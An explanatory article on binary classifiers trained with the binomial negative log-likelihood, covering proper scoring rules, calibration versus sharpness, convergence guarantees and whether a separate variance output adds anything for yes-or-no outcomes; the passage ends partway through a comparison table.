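# Training probabilistic binary classifiers with the binomial negative log-likelihood, and the calibration of their uncertainty

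## Yes-or-no outcomes, predicted probabilities and calibration

A probabilistic binary classifier estimates the probability of an event with two possible outcomes, instead of only predicting yes or no. Weather services use such models to forecast rain, doctors to estimate the risk of a disease, and AI developers to estimate whether a language model's answer is correct. Developers usually train them by minimising the binomial negative log-likelihood, which means adjusting the model to assign as high a probability as possible to the outcomes that occurred in past cases. People who rely on such a model want to know whether they can trust its probabilities, and whether it should also output a measure of how uncertain those probabilities are.

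A forecaster announces a probability of rain each morning. In the evening she learns only whether it rained, which is coded as 1 (rain) or 0 (no rain). If she announced 0.7 and it rained, the rain does not confirm the 0.7, because it is also compatible with a forecast of 0.2. The same is true of a model that puts 0.7 on an answer being correct, because the grader only marks the answer right or wrong.

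Höltgen (2026) points out in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* that the difference between 0.6 and 0.9 shows only over many forecasts, where about 60 of 100 events forecast at 0.6 should occur, compared with about 90 of 100 at 0.9. The exact probability also matters for decisions. Suppose carrying an umbrella on a dry day causes 1 unit of annoyance and being caught in the rain without one causes 3. Carrying it is then the better choice whenever the probability of rain exceeds 0.25, so a forecast of "probably not" is not enough to decide.

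The teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) write p for the true probability of a 1 and q for the probability that the forecaster states. Höltgen argues that every probability, including a supposedly true one, depends on a choice of what to look at and a rule for turning it into a number. Doctors told the actor Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, presumably from statistics on women with a particular genetic mutation, but doctors who grouped women differently could have arrived at another figure. Even roulette odds depend on what the player looks at. In the 1960s, Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted the wheel better than uniform odds do. A reader who accepts only part of Höltgen's argument can still take p, for a classifier, to mean the proportion of 1s among many cases with the same input, even if the data contain only one such case.

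### The likelihood of a run of outcomes

The simplest distribution for a yes-or-no outcome is the Bernoulli distribution. The outcome Y equals 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p, and one formula covers both:

Pr(Y = y) = p^y (1 − p)^(1 − y), for y = 0 or 1.

The probability p^y (1 − p)^(1 − y) equals p when y = 1 and 1 − p when y = 0, because in each case one of the factors becomes 1. The value of p determines the whole distribution, including its variance.

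Now take n days that share the same p and whose outcomes do not influence one another. The number of rainy days among them, k, follows the binomial distribution:

Pr(k rainy days in n) = C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k).

The binomial coefficient C(n, k) counts the orders in which k rainy days can fall among n days. Two rainy days in three can come as rain-rain-dry, rain-dry-rain or dry-rain-rain. Each order has probability p²(1 − p), so the total probability is 3p²(1 − p).

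To fit a model, we take the outcomes as known and look for the q that makes them most probable. With the data fixed, the formula is a function of q called the likelihood. The Johns Hopkins course notes *Maximum Likelihood Estimation* work through an example with 22 successes in 100 trials. The probability of that result is about 0.0002 at q = 0.10, 0.085 at 0.20, 0.096 at 0.22 and 0.075 at 0.25. The likelihood peaks at q = 0.22, the observed fraction of successes.

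Taking the logarithm and flipping the sign turns the highest likelihood into the lowest loss:

−log C(n, k) − k log q − (n − k) log(1 − q).

The first term contains n and k but no q, so it is the same number for every candidate q. For 22 successes in 100 trials it is about −50.35. With that term the loss is 8.53 at q = 0.10 and 2.34 at q = 0.22; without it the two values are 58.87 and 52.69. The gap between the candidates is about 6.2 either way and the minimum stays at 0.22, so the coefficient drops out and leaves

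−k log q − (n − k) log(1 − q).

If the outcomes are recorded one at a time, the binomial coefficient does not appear, because the probability of a particular sequence is the product of its Bernoulli probabilities, q^k (1 − q)^(n − k). Rodríguez illustrates the equivalence in *Logit Models for Binary Data* with a 1975 survey of contraceptive use among 1,607 married women in Fiji. Treating the data as 1,607 separate zeros and ones gives the same estimates and standard errors as treating them as counts in sixteen groups defined by age, education and the wish for more children. Rigon notes in his lecture slides that the two likelihoods differ only by a constant factor, and that one can always split groups into single cases but can group cases only if they share the same explanatory values. The sentences or images given to a network rarely repeat. When they don't, each case is its own group with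 n = 1, so the coefficient equals 1 and the binomial likelihood is the Bernoulli likelihood.

Some software includes the binomial coefficient in the loss, as the R function in the Johns Hopkins notes does, and some omits it. Two programs can therefore report different losses for the same model on the same grouped data. Both losses are correct, but only differences between models scored by the same program are meaningful.

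### One loss under several names

For a single case the loss is

−y log q − (1 − y) log(1 − q).

If a forecaster gives outcome 1 the probability q, the loss is −log q when the outcome is 1 and −log(1 − q) when it is 0. In both cases, it is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Berzal (2025), in *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions*, derives the training objective by multiplying the Bernoulli probabilities of all the cases, each with its own q, taking the logarithm to turn the product into a sum, reversing the sign and dividing by the number of cases. The logarithm does not change which model is best, because it is an increasing function, and it avoids a product of thousands of small numbers that would round to zero. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the cases are independent, which Berzal warns is not always true of real data.

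With natural logarithms, a forecast of 0.9 for rain has a loss of 0.105 if it rains and 2.303 if it does not. A forecast of 0.5 has a loss of 0.693 either way. If the event does not occur, a forecast of 0.99 has a loss of 4.605 and a forecast of exactly 1 has an infinite loss. The *log_loss* function in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, avoids infinite losses by clipping probabilities slightly away from 0 and 1. Its documentation gives an example with four e-mails, two spam and two not. The model assigns the correct labels probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.65, for an average loss of 0.216, and the 0.65 prediction contributes about half of the total loss.

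The same page lists "logistic loss" and "cross-entropy loss" as other names for log loss, and other scikit-learn pages also use "binomial deviance" and "binary crossentropy". Raschka's *Negative log-likelihood* derives the logistic loss by negating the log-likelihood of a logistic regression. Likelihood and deviance are terms from statistics, while cross-entropy comes from information theory. In statistics, deviance usually includes an extra factor of two, and some programs sum the losses while others average them, but neither difference changes where the minimum is. Log loss, binary cross-entropy and the binomial negative log-likelihood are therefore the same training objective. Its main advantage is that its expected value is lowest when q equals p, though a real network trained on limited data may not reach that point.

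### From input to logit to probability

A neural network passes an input, such as pressure and humidity readings or the text of a question and its answer, through successive layers. The last layer computes a weighted sum of the features from the earlier layers, plus a constant. The result, z, can be any real number, including numbers below 0 or above 1.

Rodríguez converts a probability q into an unbounded number in two steps. The first gives the odds, q/(1 − q), which cannot fall below 0 but have no upper limit. The second takes the logarithm of the odds, which removes the lower limit too. The result, log(q/(1 − q)), is the logit, which is 0 at q = 0.5, negative below that and positive above. In the Fiji survey, 507 of the 1,607 women were using contraception, a proportion of 0.316, so the odds are 0.461 and the logit is −0.775.

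The designer of a classifier interprets z as a logit and reverses these steps with the sigmoid function, also known as the logistic function:

q = e^z / (1 + e^z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid maps a logit of −0.775 back to a probability of 0.316. Equal changes in the logit produce unequal changes in the probability. Adding 0.4 to the logit moves a probability of 0.5 to 0.6 but 0.95 only to 0.97, and no finite logit gives a probability of 1. Berzal describes a network with one sigmoid output and log loss as a logistic regression, the standard statistical model for yes-or-no data, on features that the network's hidden layers have learned.

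Training software often computes the loss directly from the logit z, without first computing the probability q. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so for a large z they round q to exactly 1, and log(1 − q) then has no finite value. PyTorch's *BCEWithLogitsLoss* avoids this by combining the sigmoid and the loss into one calculation. Algebraically, the loss is log(1 + e^z) − yz, which is about 40 when z = 40 and the outcome y is 0.

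### Calibration and sharpness

A forecaster is calibrated if, for every probability q she uses, a fraction q of the cases to which she assigns q have outcome 1. For example, it snows on 90% of the days for which she forecasts a 90% chance of snow. Höltgen prefers a broader definition, under which forecasts are calibrated on any chosen set of cases if they add up to the number of events that occur in that set. The usual definition applies this to each set of cases with equal forecasts. Under both definitions, calibration depends on how many events occur in a set, not on which ones.

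Nobody can check calibration on a single case, and small samples can mislead. Höltgen's bound gives some idea of how many cases are needed. If forecasts are off by 0.2 on average over a large population of cases, fewer than 0.4% of samples of 500 cases will show an average error below 0.05.

Sharpness is how far the forecasts move away from the base rate, the overall frequency of the event, towards 0 and 1. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, put the contrast neatly, though they were writing about forecasts of continuous quantities such as wind speed: calibration is a joint property of forecasts and outcomes, while sharpness belongs to the forecasts alone. Over 100 days, 50 of them rainy, five forecasters might compare like this:

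| Forecaster | Forecasts | Days on which it rained | Calibrated? | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% on all 100 days | 50 of 100 | Yes | 0.693 |
| Informed | 80% on 50 days, 20% on the other 50 | 40 of 50, 10 of 50 | Yes | 0.500 |
| Overconfident | 95% and 5% on those same days | 40 of 50, 10 of 50 | No | 0.640 |
| Timid | 75% on every rainy day, 25% on every dry day | 50 of 50, 0 of 50 | No | 0.288 |
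| Perfect | 100% on every rainy day, 0% on every dry day | 50 of 50, 0 of 50 | Yes | 0 |

The base-rate, timid and perfect forecasters are adapted from an example in Foster and Hart's *Calibeating* (2022) in which it rains every other day. The base-rate forecaster is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which days will have rain. *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers* (2013) calls such forecasts useless. Following the statisticians DeGroot and Fienberg, it ranks forecasters by "refinement", with the base-rate forecaster at the bottom and the perfect forecaster at the top. The Met Office's *Reliability and sharpness diagrams* page notes that forecasts near the base rate give a planner little more than the historical record does.

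In the umbrella example above, the less informative forecast leads to a larger total loss. If the forecast is 50% every morning, the person carries an umbrella every day and loses 1 on each of the 50 dry days, for a total of 50. With the informed forecaster's probabilities, the same person carries it only on the 80% days. They lose 1 on each of the 10 dry days among these and 30 from ten soakings on the other days, for a total of 40.

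Sharper forecasts are no improvement if they are not calibrated. The overconfident forecaster sorts the days into the same two groups as the informed one, but gives probabilities closer to 0 and 1. Someone who trusts those probabilities makes the same umbrella decisions and pays the same 40, but expected to pay 10. For this reason, JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide by specialists in checking weather forecasts, distinguishes sharpness from resolution. Sharpness is the tendency to forecast extreme values, right or wrong, and resolution is the ability to sort events into groups in which they occur at different rates. Gneiting and colleagues therefore recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated.

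Calibration on its own is also a poor test of skill. The timid forecaster is miscalibrated, yet her average log loss is well below that of the informed forecaster, who is calibrated. The timid forecaster separates wet days from dry ones without a mistake, and her only error is in the probabilities she assigns to them. Foster and Hart cite a stronger reason, a 1998 result by Foster and Vohra: a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can follow a procedure that guarantees calibrated forecasts in the long run, whatever the weather.

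### What a model could output

A forecaster who knows that the probability of rain, p, is exactly 0.5 still cannot tell whether it will rain. Statisticians call this randomness in the outcome aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance of the probability, such as not knowing whether p is 0.3 or 0.7, and observing more days like this one can reduce it.

A single probability q cannot distinguish a 0.7 based on thousands of similar days from a 0.7 that is little better than a guess, so some developers want the model to output more. The simplest design has one final logit and outputs one probability. Another outputs a mean and a standard deviation, like models that predict a quantity such as temperature. The most ambitious design outputs a whole distribution over the probability, which can differ between the two cases.

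## The case for training a single probability with log loss

Many statisticians prefer the simplest of these designs, in which one logit becomes one probability. Since p determines the whole distribution, a model that outputs the right probability has nothing else to predict about the outcome. They argue that minimising log loss leads a model to the right probability, even though that probability is never given in training. The argument combines a mathematical fact about the loss, which can be proved in a few lines, with several assumptions about the model and its training data that are much harder to check.

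### Scores that reward honest forecasts

The mathematical fact came out of a long dispute about how to grade weather forecasters. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, warned that a poorly chosen score leads forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system", where they work out which forecast will score well instead of what the weather will do. Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, proposed that forecasters state probabilities and be scored by squared error.

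In Brier's example, it rained on three of ten occasions, and the forecasts scored 0.19. He added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles the usual figure. A forecaster who cannot tell one occasion from another would do best by always stating 0.3, which would score 0.42. Always ruling out rain because dry weather is more common would score 0.60. Brier wrote that a forecaster who tries to beat the score with unjustified zeros and ones is "fooling nobody but himself". But an incentive to be honest does not make a forecaster skilled. When Brier tabulated 85 rain forecasts, rain was more frequent at higher stated probabilities, but he concluded that the forecaster still needed to adjust his scale.

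Two years later I. J. Good proposed scoring a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, which is log loss with the sign reversed. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the general idea of a score that encourages honesty to Good, and the word "proper" to Winkler and Murphy in 1968. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit McCarthy with the first clear statement of the property, in 1956. In 1971 Savage used such scores as a foundation for the theory of subjective probability, in which a probability expresses a person's degree of belief. Gneiting and Raftery's report, published as a journal article in 2007, extended the theory of proper scores to outcomes of any kind, including continuous quantities such as temperature.

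Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, describe the setting as a game against Nature. A player who believes an event has probability p states a probability q and receives a penalty that depends on q and on whether the event happens. The player's expected penalty is the average of the two possible penalties, weighted by p and 1 − p. The score is proper if no report has a lower expected penalty than the honest one, q = p, and strictly proper if every other report has a higher one.

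*Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of a player who believes an event has probability 0.6. Under squared error, the expected penalty is 0.24 for stating 0.6 and 0.2425 for stating 0.65, so exaggerating increases the expected penalty. Under log loss, the same reports have expected penalties of 0.673 and 0.678.

Predd and colleagues also prove that, under any strictly proper score that changes continuously with the forecast, a set of forecasts that contradict one another always scores worse than some consistent set, whatever happens. No other set of forecasts beats a consistent set in every outcome. Suppose someone gives heavy rain a probability of 0.95 and any rain a probability of 0.55. These contradict each other because heavy rain is rain. Forecasts of 0.6 for heavy rain and 0.9 for any rain have a lower total squared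 error in every case: 0.17 against 0.205 if it rains heavily, 0.37 against 1.105 if it rains lightly, and 1.17 against 1.205 if it stays dry.

Machine learning uses the same mathematics but interprets p differently. For Savage, p was the forecaster's private belief, and the score gave the forecaster a reason to reveal it. For a developer, p is the frequency of the outcome in the population that produced the data. The expected loss has the same formula in both cases, so a model minimises it by outputting p, just as a forecaster does by reporting p.

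### Why log loss is lowest at the true probability

Suppose the outcome is 1 with probability p and the model outputs q. The loss is −log q with probability p and −log(1 − q) with probability 1 − p, so the expected loss is

L(p, q) = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q).

To find the best q, hold p fixed and differentiate with respect to q:

dL/dq = −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q) = (q − p) / (q(1 − q)).

The slope's numerator over the common denominator q(1 − q) is −p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, which simplifies to q − p. The denominator is positive when q is strictly between 0 and 1, so the expected loss falls while q is below p and rises once q is above it. The expected loss therefore has exactly one minimum, at q = p.

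The Book of Statistical Proofs' *Log probability is strictly proper scoring rule* reaches the same result through the second derivative, p/q² + (1 − p)/(1 − q)², which is always positive, so the expected loss has a single minimum. The result still holds when q can be 0 or 1. If p is strictly between 0 and 1, an output of exactly 0 or 1 has an infinite expected loss. If p = 1, the expected loss is −log q, which is lowest at q = 1. Similarly, if p = 0, it is lowest at q = 0.

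Adding and subtracting the same terms splits the expected loss into two parts:

L(p, q) = [−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)] + [p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))].

The first bracket is the entropy of p, a measure of how unpredictable the outcome is. It does not contain q, so no choice of output can reduce it. The second bracket is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from p to q, which measures how far the output is from the true probability. It is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. This follows from the inequality log t ≤ t − 1, which holds for every positive t, with equality only at t = 1. Applying it to both logarithms shows that the negative of the divergence, p log(q/p) + (1 − p) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)), is at most (q − p) + (p − q) = 0.

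For p = 0.7 the numbers are as follows, with the expected absolute error alongside for comparison.

| Output q | Expected log loss | Entropy of p | Divergence from p to q | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.082 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0.611 | 0 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.765 | 0.611 | 0.154 | 0.34 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.611 | infinite | 0.30 |

The outputs 0.5 and 0.9 are both 0.2 away from the true probability of 0.7, but the overconfident 0.9 has almost twice the avoidable loss. Even a perfect forecast has an expected loss of 0.611, and in practice the developer does not know this minimum. An average loss of 0.611 on real data might come from perfect forecasts of events that happen 70% of the time, or from poor forecasts of events that a better model could predict almost with certainty.

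Savage's work leads to a geometric version of the same proof. Plotted against p, the entropy rises from zero at p = 0 to 0.693 at p = 0.5 and falls back to zero at p = 1, bending downwards throughout. For a fixed output such as q = 0.9, the expected loss is a straight line in p, from 2.303 at p = 0 to 0.105 at p = 1, and it touches the entropy curve only at p = 0.9. At p = 0.7 the line is at 0.765 and the curve at 0.611. A curve that bends downwards lies below each of its tangent lines except where they touch, so the expected loss of any output is at least the entropy, and equals it only when p = q. Gneiting and Raftery prove that essentially every strictly proper score for yes-or-no outcomes comes from a curve of this kind. Squared error comes from the curve p(1 − p).

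### Why absolute error fails

Using the absolute difference between the predicted probability and the outcome as the loss would reward exaggerated predictions. Its expected value is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, which equals p + (1 − 2p)q. This is a straight line in q, so the best output is 1 if p is above 0.5 and 0 if p is below 0.5. The table shows that for p = 0.7, an output of 0.7 has an expected error of 0.42, while an output of 1 has an expected error of only 0.30. Predd and colleagues' player, who believes 0.6, would also gain by exaggerating, since moving from 0.6 to 0.65 cuts the expected absolute error from 0.48 to 0.47.

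*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes the same mistake as a payment scheme. If an employer pays an expert the probability that the expert gave to the eventual outcome, an expert who believes 0.7 expects to earn 0.58 by reporting honestly and 0.70 by claiming certainty. If the employer pays the logarithm of that probability instead, honest reporting has the highest expected payment, and claiming certainty risks an infinite loss.

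Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, explain that absolute error looks better than it is when |q − y| is confused with |q − p|. Here q is the predicted probability, y is the outcome and p is the true probability. Minimising |q − p| would work well, but p is unknown. A developer can only average |q − y| over many outcomes, and that average is a different function of q. No other loss computed from outcomes averages to |q − p| either, because for fixed q the average of any such loss is linear in p, while |q − p| has a kink at p = q.

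Buja and colleagues check every loss of the form |q − y| raised to a positive power and find that only the second power, squared error, is proper. Misclassification loss, which counts wrong yes-or-no predictions, is proper but not strictly proper. If p = 0.7, an output of 0.51 has the same expected loss as an output of 0.7, so minimising this loss only trains a model to put its output on the same side of 0.5 as p.

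The hinge loss, which is used to train support vector machines, has a similar defect. *Consistency and Finite Sample Behavior of Binary Class Probability Estimation* (Mey and Loog, 2020) shows that no function can recover p from the best output under hinge loss, because every p strictly between 0.5 and 1 has the same best output. Users who want probabilities from a support vector machine have to fit another model, often a logistic regression, to its outputs.

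### Learning probabilities from outcomes alone

Training with log loss requires only the outcomes, not their true probabilities, because the errors from single outcomes cancel out over many cases. This is easiest to see from the slope of the loss with respect to the logit z. For one case, the loss is log(1 + e^z) − yz and its slope is q − y, the model's probability minus the outcome. Training moves the logit against this slope.

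Suppose a model outputs 0.5 for ten cases with the same input, seven of which turn out to be 1. The slope of the loss with respect to the logit is −0.5 for each 1, which pushes the logit up, and +0.5 for each 0, which pushes it down. The average is (7 × −0.5 + 3 × 0.5)/10 = −0.2, so the logit rises. At an output of 0.7, the slopes are −0.3 for the seven 1s and +0.7 for the three 0s. They sum to −2.1 + 2.1 = 0, so the logit stays where it is, even though no individual slope is zero. In general, the average slope approaches q − p as cases accumulate, where q is the model's output and p is the true probability of a 1, although the calculation uses only q and the outcomes.

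The same cancellation lets a developer compare two models without knowing the true probability. An exercise in *Proper Scoring Rules* is to explain why a forecaster who is right about p must beat one who is wrong in the long run. Suppose it rains with probability 0.7 each day, Alice states 0.7 and Babur states 0.9. Babur has the lower loss on a rainy day, 0.105 against Alice's 0.357, but the higher loss on a dry day, 2.303 against 1.204. Over many days, the average loss approaches 0.611 for Alice and 0.765 for Babur.

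The entropy is the same for both forecasters, so subtracting one average loss from the other leaves only the difference in their divergences from the truth, 0.154. A developer who compares two models on a large set of fresh cases can therefore tell which is closer to the true probabilities in Kullback-Leibler divergence, but not how close either one is.

### From the loss to a trained model

Strict propriety concerns the average loss at one input over infinitely many outcomes. A developer has a limited number of outcomes spread over many inputs, most of which occur once. Applying strict propriety to such data takes a longer argument, and opponents of the single-probability design object to some parts of that argument and accept others.

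Let p(x) be the true probability of a 1 given the input x, and let q(x) be the model's output. The expected log loss over the population is the average over inputs of the entropy of p(x) plus the divergence from p(x) to q(x). Because the model's output at one input does not affect the loss at another, setting q(x) = p(x) at every input gives the lowest possible expected loss. Waghmare and Ziegel also give the converse, that only a strictly proper loss has the true conditional probabilities as its unique minimiser in every possible population. Squared error is also strictly proper, so the argument so far does not favour log loss over it. Critics accept this theorem but question the assumptions needed to apply it.

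One assumption is that the model can represent p(x). A logistic regression on air pressure alone can only output probabilities whose logit is a linear function of pressure, so no weights will match a true logit that rises and then falls. Mey and Loog prove that the model with the lowest expected loss gives the true probabilities, except on a set of inputs with probability zero, if and only if the model class (the set of functions that a given design can represent) contains the true function. Otherwise, the model with the lowest expected loss is the closest approximation in the class, which need not be calibrated. Critics attack this assumption more than any other because developers cannot confirm that the class contains the true function.

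The developer cannot compute the expected loss, so they minimise the average loss on the training cases and hope that the two are close. For a single model chosen in advance, the law of large numbers makes them close, given enough independent cases from one population. But the developer chooses the model that best fits the training data, so the law alone does not guarantee that the two losses are close for that model.

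In an extreme case, every training input occurs once, each outcome is 1 with probability 0.7, and the model can assign a separate probability to every input. The model can then reach zero training loss by outputting 1 for each input whose outcome was 1 and 0 for the rest, but its expected loss on fresh outcomes for the same inputs is infinite.

Excluding such models requires the average training loss to be close to the expected loss for all the functions in the class at once. This happens if the class is small enough for the amount of data. One measure of size is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a class can label in every possible combination. Large neural networks can often memorise their training data, so critics question this condition as well. Their objection is weaker for a logistic regression with ten input variables and a million cases.

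Training must also find weights close to the best ones. For logistic regression, the average log loss is a convex function of the weights, so an optimiser cannot get stuck in a false minimum. Networks with hidden layers have no such guarantee, and their developers often stop training early on purpose.

If all these assumptions hold, the model's excess loss (its expected loss minus the lowest possible expected loss) shrinks to zero as the data grow. When the class contains the truth, the excess loss equals the average divergence from p(x) to q(x), which is zero only if the two are equal, so the fitted probabilities converge to the true ones. Mey and Loog prove this convergence for log loss and other strictly proper losses. Gneiting and Raftery make the same point about models with a fixed set of parameters, for which maximum likelihood is the special case that uses the logarithmic score.

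The true conditional probability p(x) is calibrated by definition, so a model that has converged to it is calibrated too. For example, the mornings for which p(x) = 0.7 may be quite different, some with low pressure and some with a wet wind from the sea, but each has a 70% chance of rain, so over many such mornings it rains on about 70% of them. This is guaranteed only for the population that supplied the training data, so a model that learned p(x) from summer mornings may not be calibrated in winter.

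The true probability also depends on the inputs. The base-rate and informed forecasters in the earlier table each state the right probability for the information they have, so the whole gap between their average log losses is a difference in entropy. The informed forecaster's entropy is lower because better inputs make the outcome more predictable. A developer who adds useful inputs and keeps minimising log loss therefore gets forecasts that are sharper as well as calibrated, without a separate objective for sharpness.

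### How quickly the estimates approach the truth

A developer with ten thousand cases needs to know how fast convergence happens, as well as that it happens in the limit. Mey and Loog give rates in two stages. They start from existing learning-theory bounds, in which the excess loss after n training cases is at most of the order of (complexity/n)^β. The complexity measures the size of the model class, and the exponent β is between 0.5 and 1. It exceeds 0.5 when the problem is easy, which here means roughly that the estimates vary less as they get closer to the best model.

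They then convert excess loss into error in the probabilities. With natural logarithms, at any single input,

|p − q| ≤ √(excess loss / 2),

and they show that no constant smaller than one half would do. The earlier example with p = 0.7 illustrates how tight the inequality can be. An output of 0.5 has an excess loss of 0.082, which allows an error of at most 0.203, and the actual error is 0.2. For an output of 0.9 the limit is looser, at 0.277.

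The inequality implies that the share of inputs in the population at which the error exceeds ε is at most the average excess loss divided by 2ε². If a model's average excess loss is 0.001, its probability is off by more than 0.1 on at most 5% of inputs, and by more than 0.05 on at most 20%. The average error is at most about 0.022. The guarantee holds with high probability over the draw of the training sample, so it can still fail for an unlucky sample.

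The error scales with the square root of the excess loss, so the exponent β strongly affects how much data is needed to reduce it. Halving the guaranteed error takes four times as much data when β = 1, because the error shrinks like 1/√n, and sixteen times as much when β = 0.5, because it shrinks like 1/n^(1/4).

The simplest model, which predicts one probability for all cases, illustrates the fast rate. Its log loss on the training data is lowest at the observed fraction of 1s, as in the example of 22 successes in 100 trials. If the true probability is 0.7, that fraction has a standard deviation of 0.046 after 100 cases and 0.0046 after 10,000. For small errors, Buja and colleagues approximate the excess log loss from predicting q when the true probability is p as (q − p)²/(2p(1 − p)). The average squared error of the observed fraction is p(1 − p)/n, so its average excess loss is about 1/(2n)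 for any p, or 0.005 after 100 cases.

The same formulas give much weaker guarantees for a model class with a large complexity. When the complexity is greater than the number of cases n, complexity/n exceeds 1 and the bound guarantees almost nothing. A large network's probabilities may still be good, but this theorem can't show that they are.

Mey and Loog compare their result with older nonparametric methods, which estimate p(x) without assuming a limited model class. Those methods converge to the true probabilities for every population, but for some populations they converge arbitrarily slowly. The guarantee on excess loss for empirical log loss minimisation over a limited class holds for a finite sample from any population. But it only guarantees coming close to the best model in the class, which gives the true probabilities only if the class contains them.

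## The case for a separate standard deviation, and what it adds for yes-or-no outcomes

A farmer cannot tell from a forecast of 5 degrees for tomorrow morning whether to expect frost. The temperature might be within a degree of the forecast or eight degrees away, and the mean is 5 either way. A network that predicts a continuous quantity therefore needs a second output to describe the spread. A second output adds much less to a classifier, because the probability of a yes-or-no outcome already determines the outcome's standard deviation.

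### Two outputs for a continuous target

In 1994 Nix and Weigend, in *Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression*, gave a network an extra output for the variance. They assumed that the target y follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution whose mean μ and variance σ² both depend on the input. Apart from a constant, the negative log-likelihood of one case is then

½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²).

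A larger variance shrinks the penalty for a large error but raises the first term. If the squared errors at some input average 4, the expected loss is 2.00 with a variance of 1, 1.19 with a variance of 4 and 1.51 with a variance of 16. The expected loss is lowest when the variance equals the average squared error. The variance does not have to be measured in advance, because the squared errors of the mean serve as its training targets.

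Nix and Weigend tested the method on 1,000 points from a known curve, with a noise level that varied along the curve. On 100,000 new points, 67.0% of the errors fell within one predicted standard deviation and 94.6% within two, close to the 68.3% and 95.4% expected for an exact Gaussian. On measurements of laser intensity, where the errors were not Gaussian, the figures were 63.1% and 88.0%.

The second output also improved the mean. On the artificial data, the squared error (as a fraction of the target's overall variance) fell from 0.593 to 0.570, compared with 0.563 for the true curve. The improvement comes from dividing each squared error by σ², which gives more weight to cases with little noise. Similarly, if two thermometers have standard deviations of 1 and 3 degrees, a plain average of their readings has a standard deviation of about 1.6 degrees, but weighting each reading by the inverse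 of its variance cuts this to 0.95.

Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2023), in *Optimal Training of Mean Variance Estimation Neural Networks*, show that for a linear model with known noise, this weighting gives the most precise unbiased linear estimate and so lowers the expected squared error on new cases. *Halo* (2026) reports that estimating the spread of a forecast helps a network even when users care only about the point forecast. Networks that output a mean and a variance are now also used within other methods, including deep ensembles, which combine several separately trained networks.

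### The standard deviation that a probability implies

A yes-or-no outcome Y is 0 or 1, so Y² = Y. Its variance is the average of Y² minus the square of the average of Y, which gives

Var(Y) = p − p² = p(1 − p).

The standard deviation is 0.5 when p = 0.5, 0.3 when p = 0.9 and about 0.1 when p = 0.99. A program can compute it from p in one line of code.

The standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome doesn't determine its probability. Solving p(1 − p) = v for p, where v is the variance, gives two answers, (1 ± √(1 − 4v))/2, except when p = 0.5. For example, if the standard deviation for whether it rains tomorrow is 0.3, the chance of rain could be 10% or 90%.

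A separate output also makes contradictory predictions possible. If a network gives a probability of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1, at least one of the two is wrong, because a yes-or-no outcome with probability 0.9 has a standard deviation of 0.3. That 0.3 describes how far the outcomes, all of them 0s and 1s, scatter around 0.9, not how uncertain the 0.9 itself is. A developer who wants to express doubt about the probability needs a different quantity, a spread over the probability itself.

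Graded outcomes are another matter. Suppose a grader gives each answer a score anywhere from 0 to 1, with partial credit, and the average score is m. Every score between 0 and 1 is at least as large as its own square, so the average of Y² is at most m, and

Var(Y) ≤ m − m² = m(1 − m).

The two sides are equal only if Y² = Y, which means every score is 0 or 1. With an average of 0.5, the variance is 0 if every answer earns half marks, 0.083 if the scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, and 0.25 if half the answers earn full marks and half earn nothing. The mean determines only the maximum variance, and a second output can indicate how far below that maximum the variance is.

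Log loss does not distinguish between graded scores with the same mean but different spreads. It is linear in the outcome, so its expected value is −m log q − (1 − m) log(1 − q), where m is the average score and q is the predicted probability. A model trained on it still learns m, but the expected loss at every q is the same whether all answers to a question score 0.7 or 70% of them score 1 and the rest score 0. A developer who grades with partial credit and cares about this difference has a good reason to add an output for the spread.

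### Gaussian loss on zeros and ones

Some developers might train a classifier with the two-output Gaussian loss anyway, treating the labels 0 and 1 as measurements. Labels that take only two values are nothing like a bell curve, yet the method recovers the right answer. Let q be the mean that the network outputs and v its variance. The average squared distance between the outcome and q is p(1 − p) + (p − q)², so the expected loss is

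½ log v + [p(1 − p) + (p − q)²] / (2v).

The best q is p for every v. With q = p, the slope in v is zero only at v = p(1 − p), so the minimum is at the true probability and the true variance.

Statisticians call twice this loss the Dawid–Sebastiani score, and *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) derives its expected value for any pair of distributions with finite variances. Waghmare and Ziegel note that it is proper well beyond the Gaussian case. In general it is not strictly proper, because it uses only the forecast's mean and variance, which many distributions share. It is strictly proper for yes-or-no outcomes, because the mean determines the whole distribution.

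So the Gaussian loss is consistent for binary labels, but its second output converges to a number that the first already implies. It also behaves badly near certainty. *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output* (2016) restricts the score to distributions with a strictly positive variance, which excludes p = 0 and p = 1. Close to those limits the lowest achievable loss, ½ log(p(1 − p)) + ½, falls without bound:

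| True probability p | Standard deviation | Lowest expected Gaussian loss | Lowest expected log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | −0.193 | 0.693 |
| 0.9 | 0.300 | −0.704 | 0.325 |
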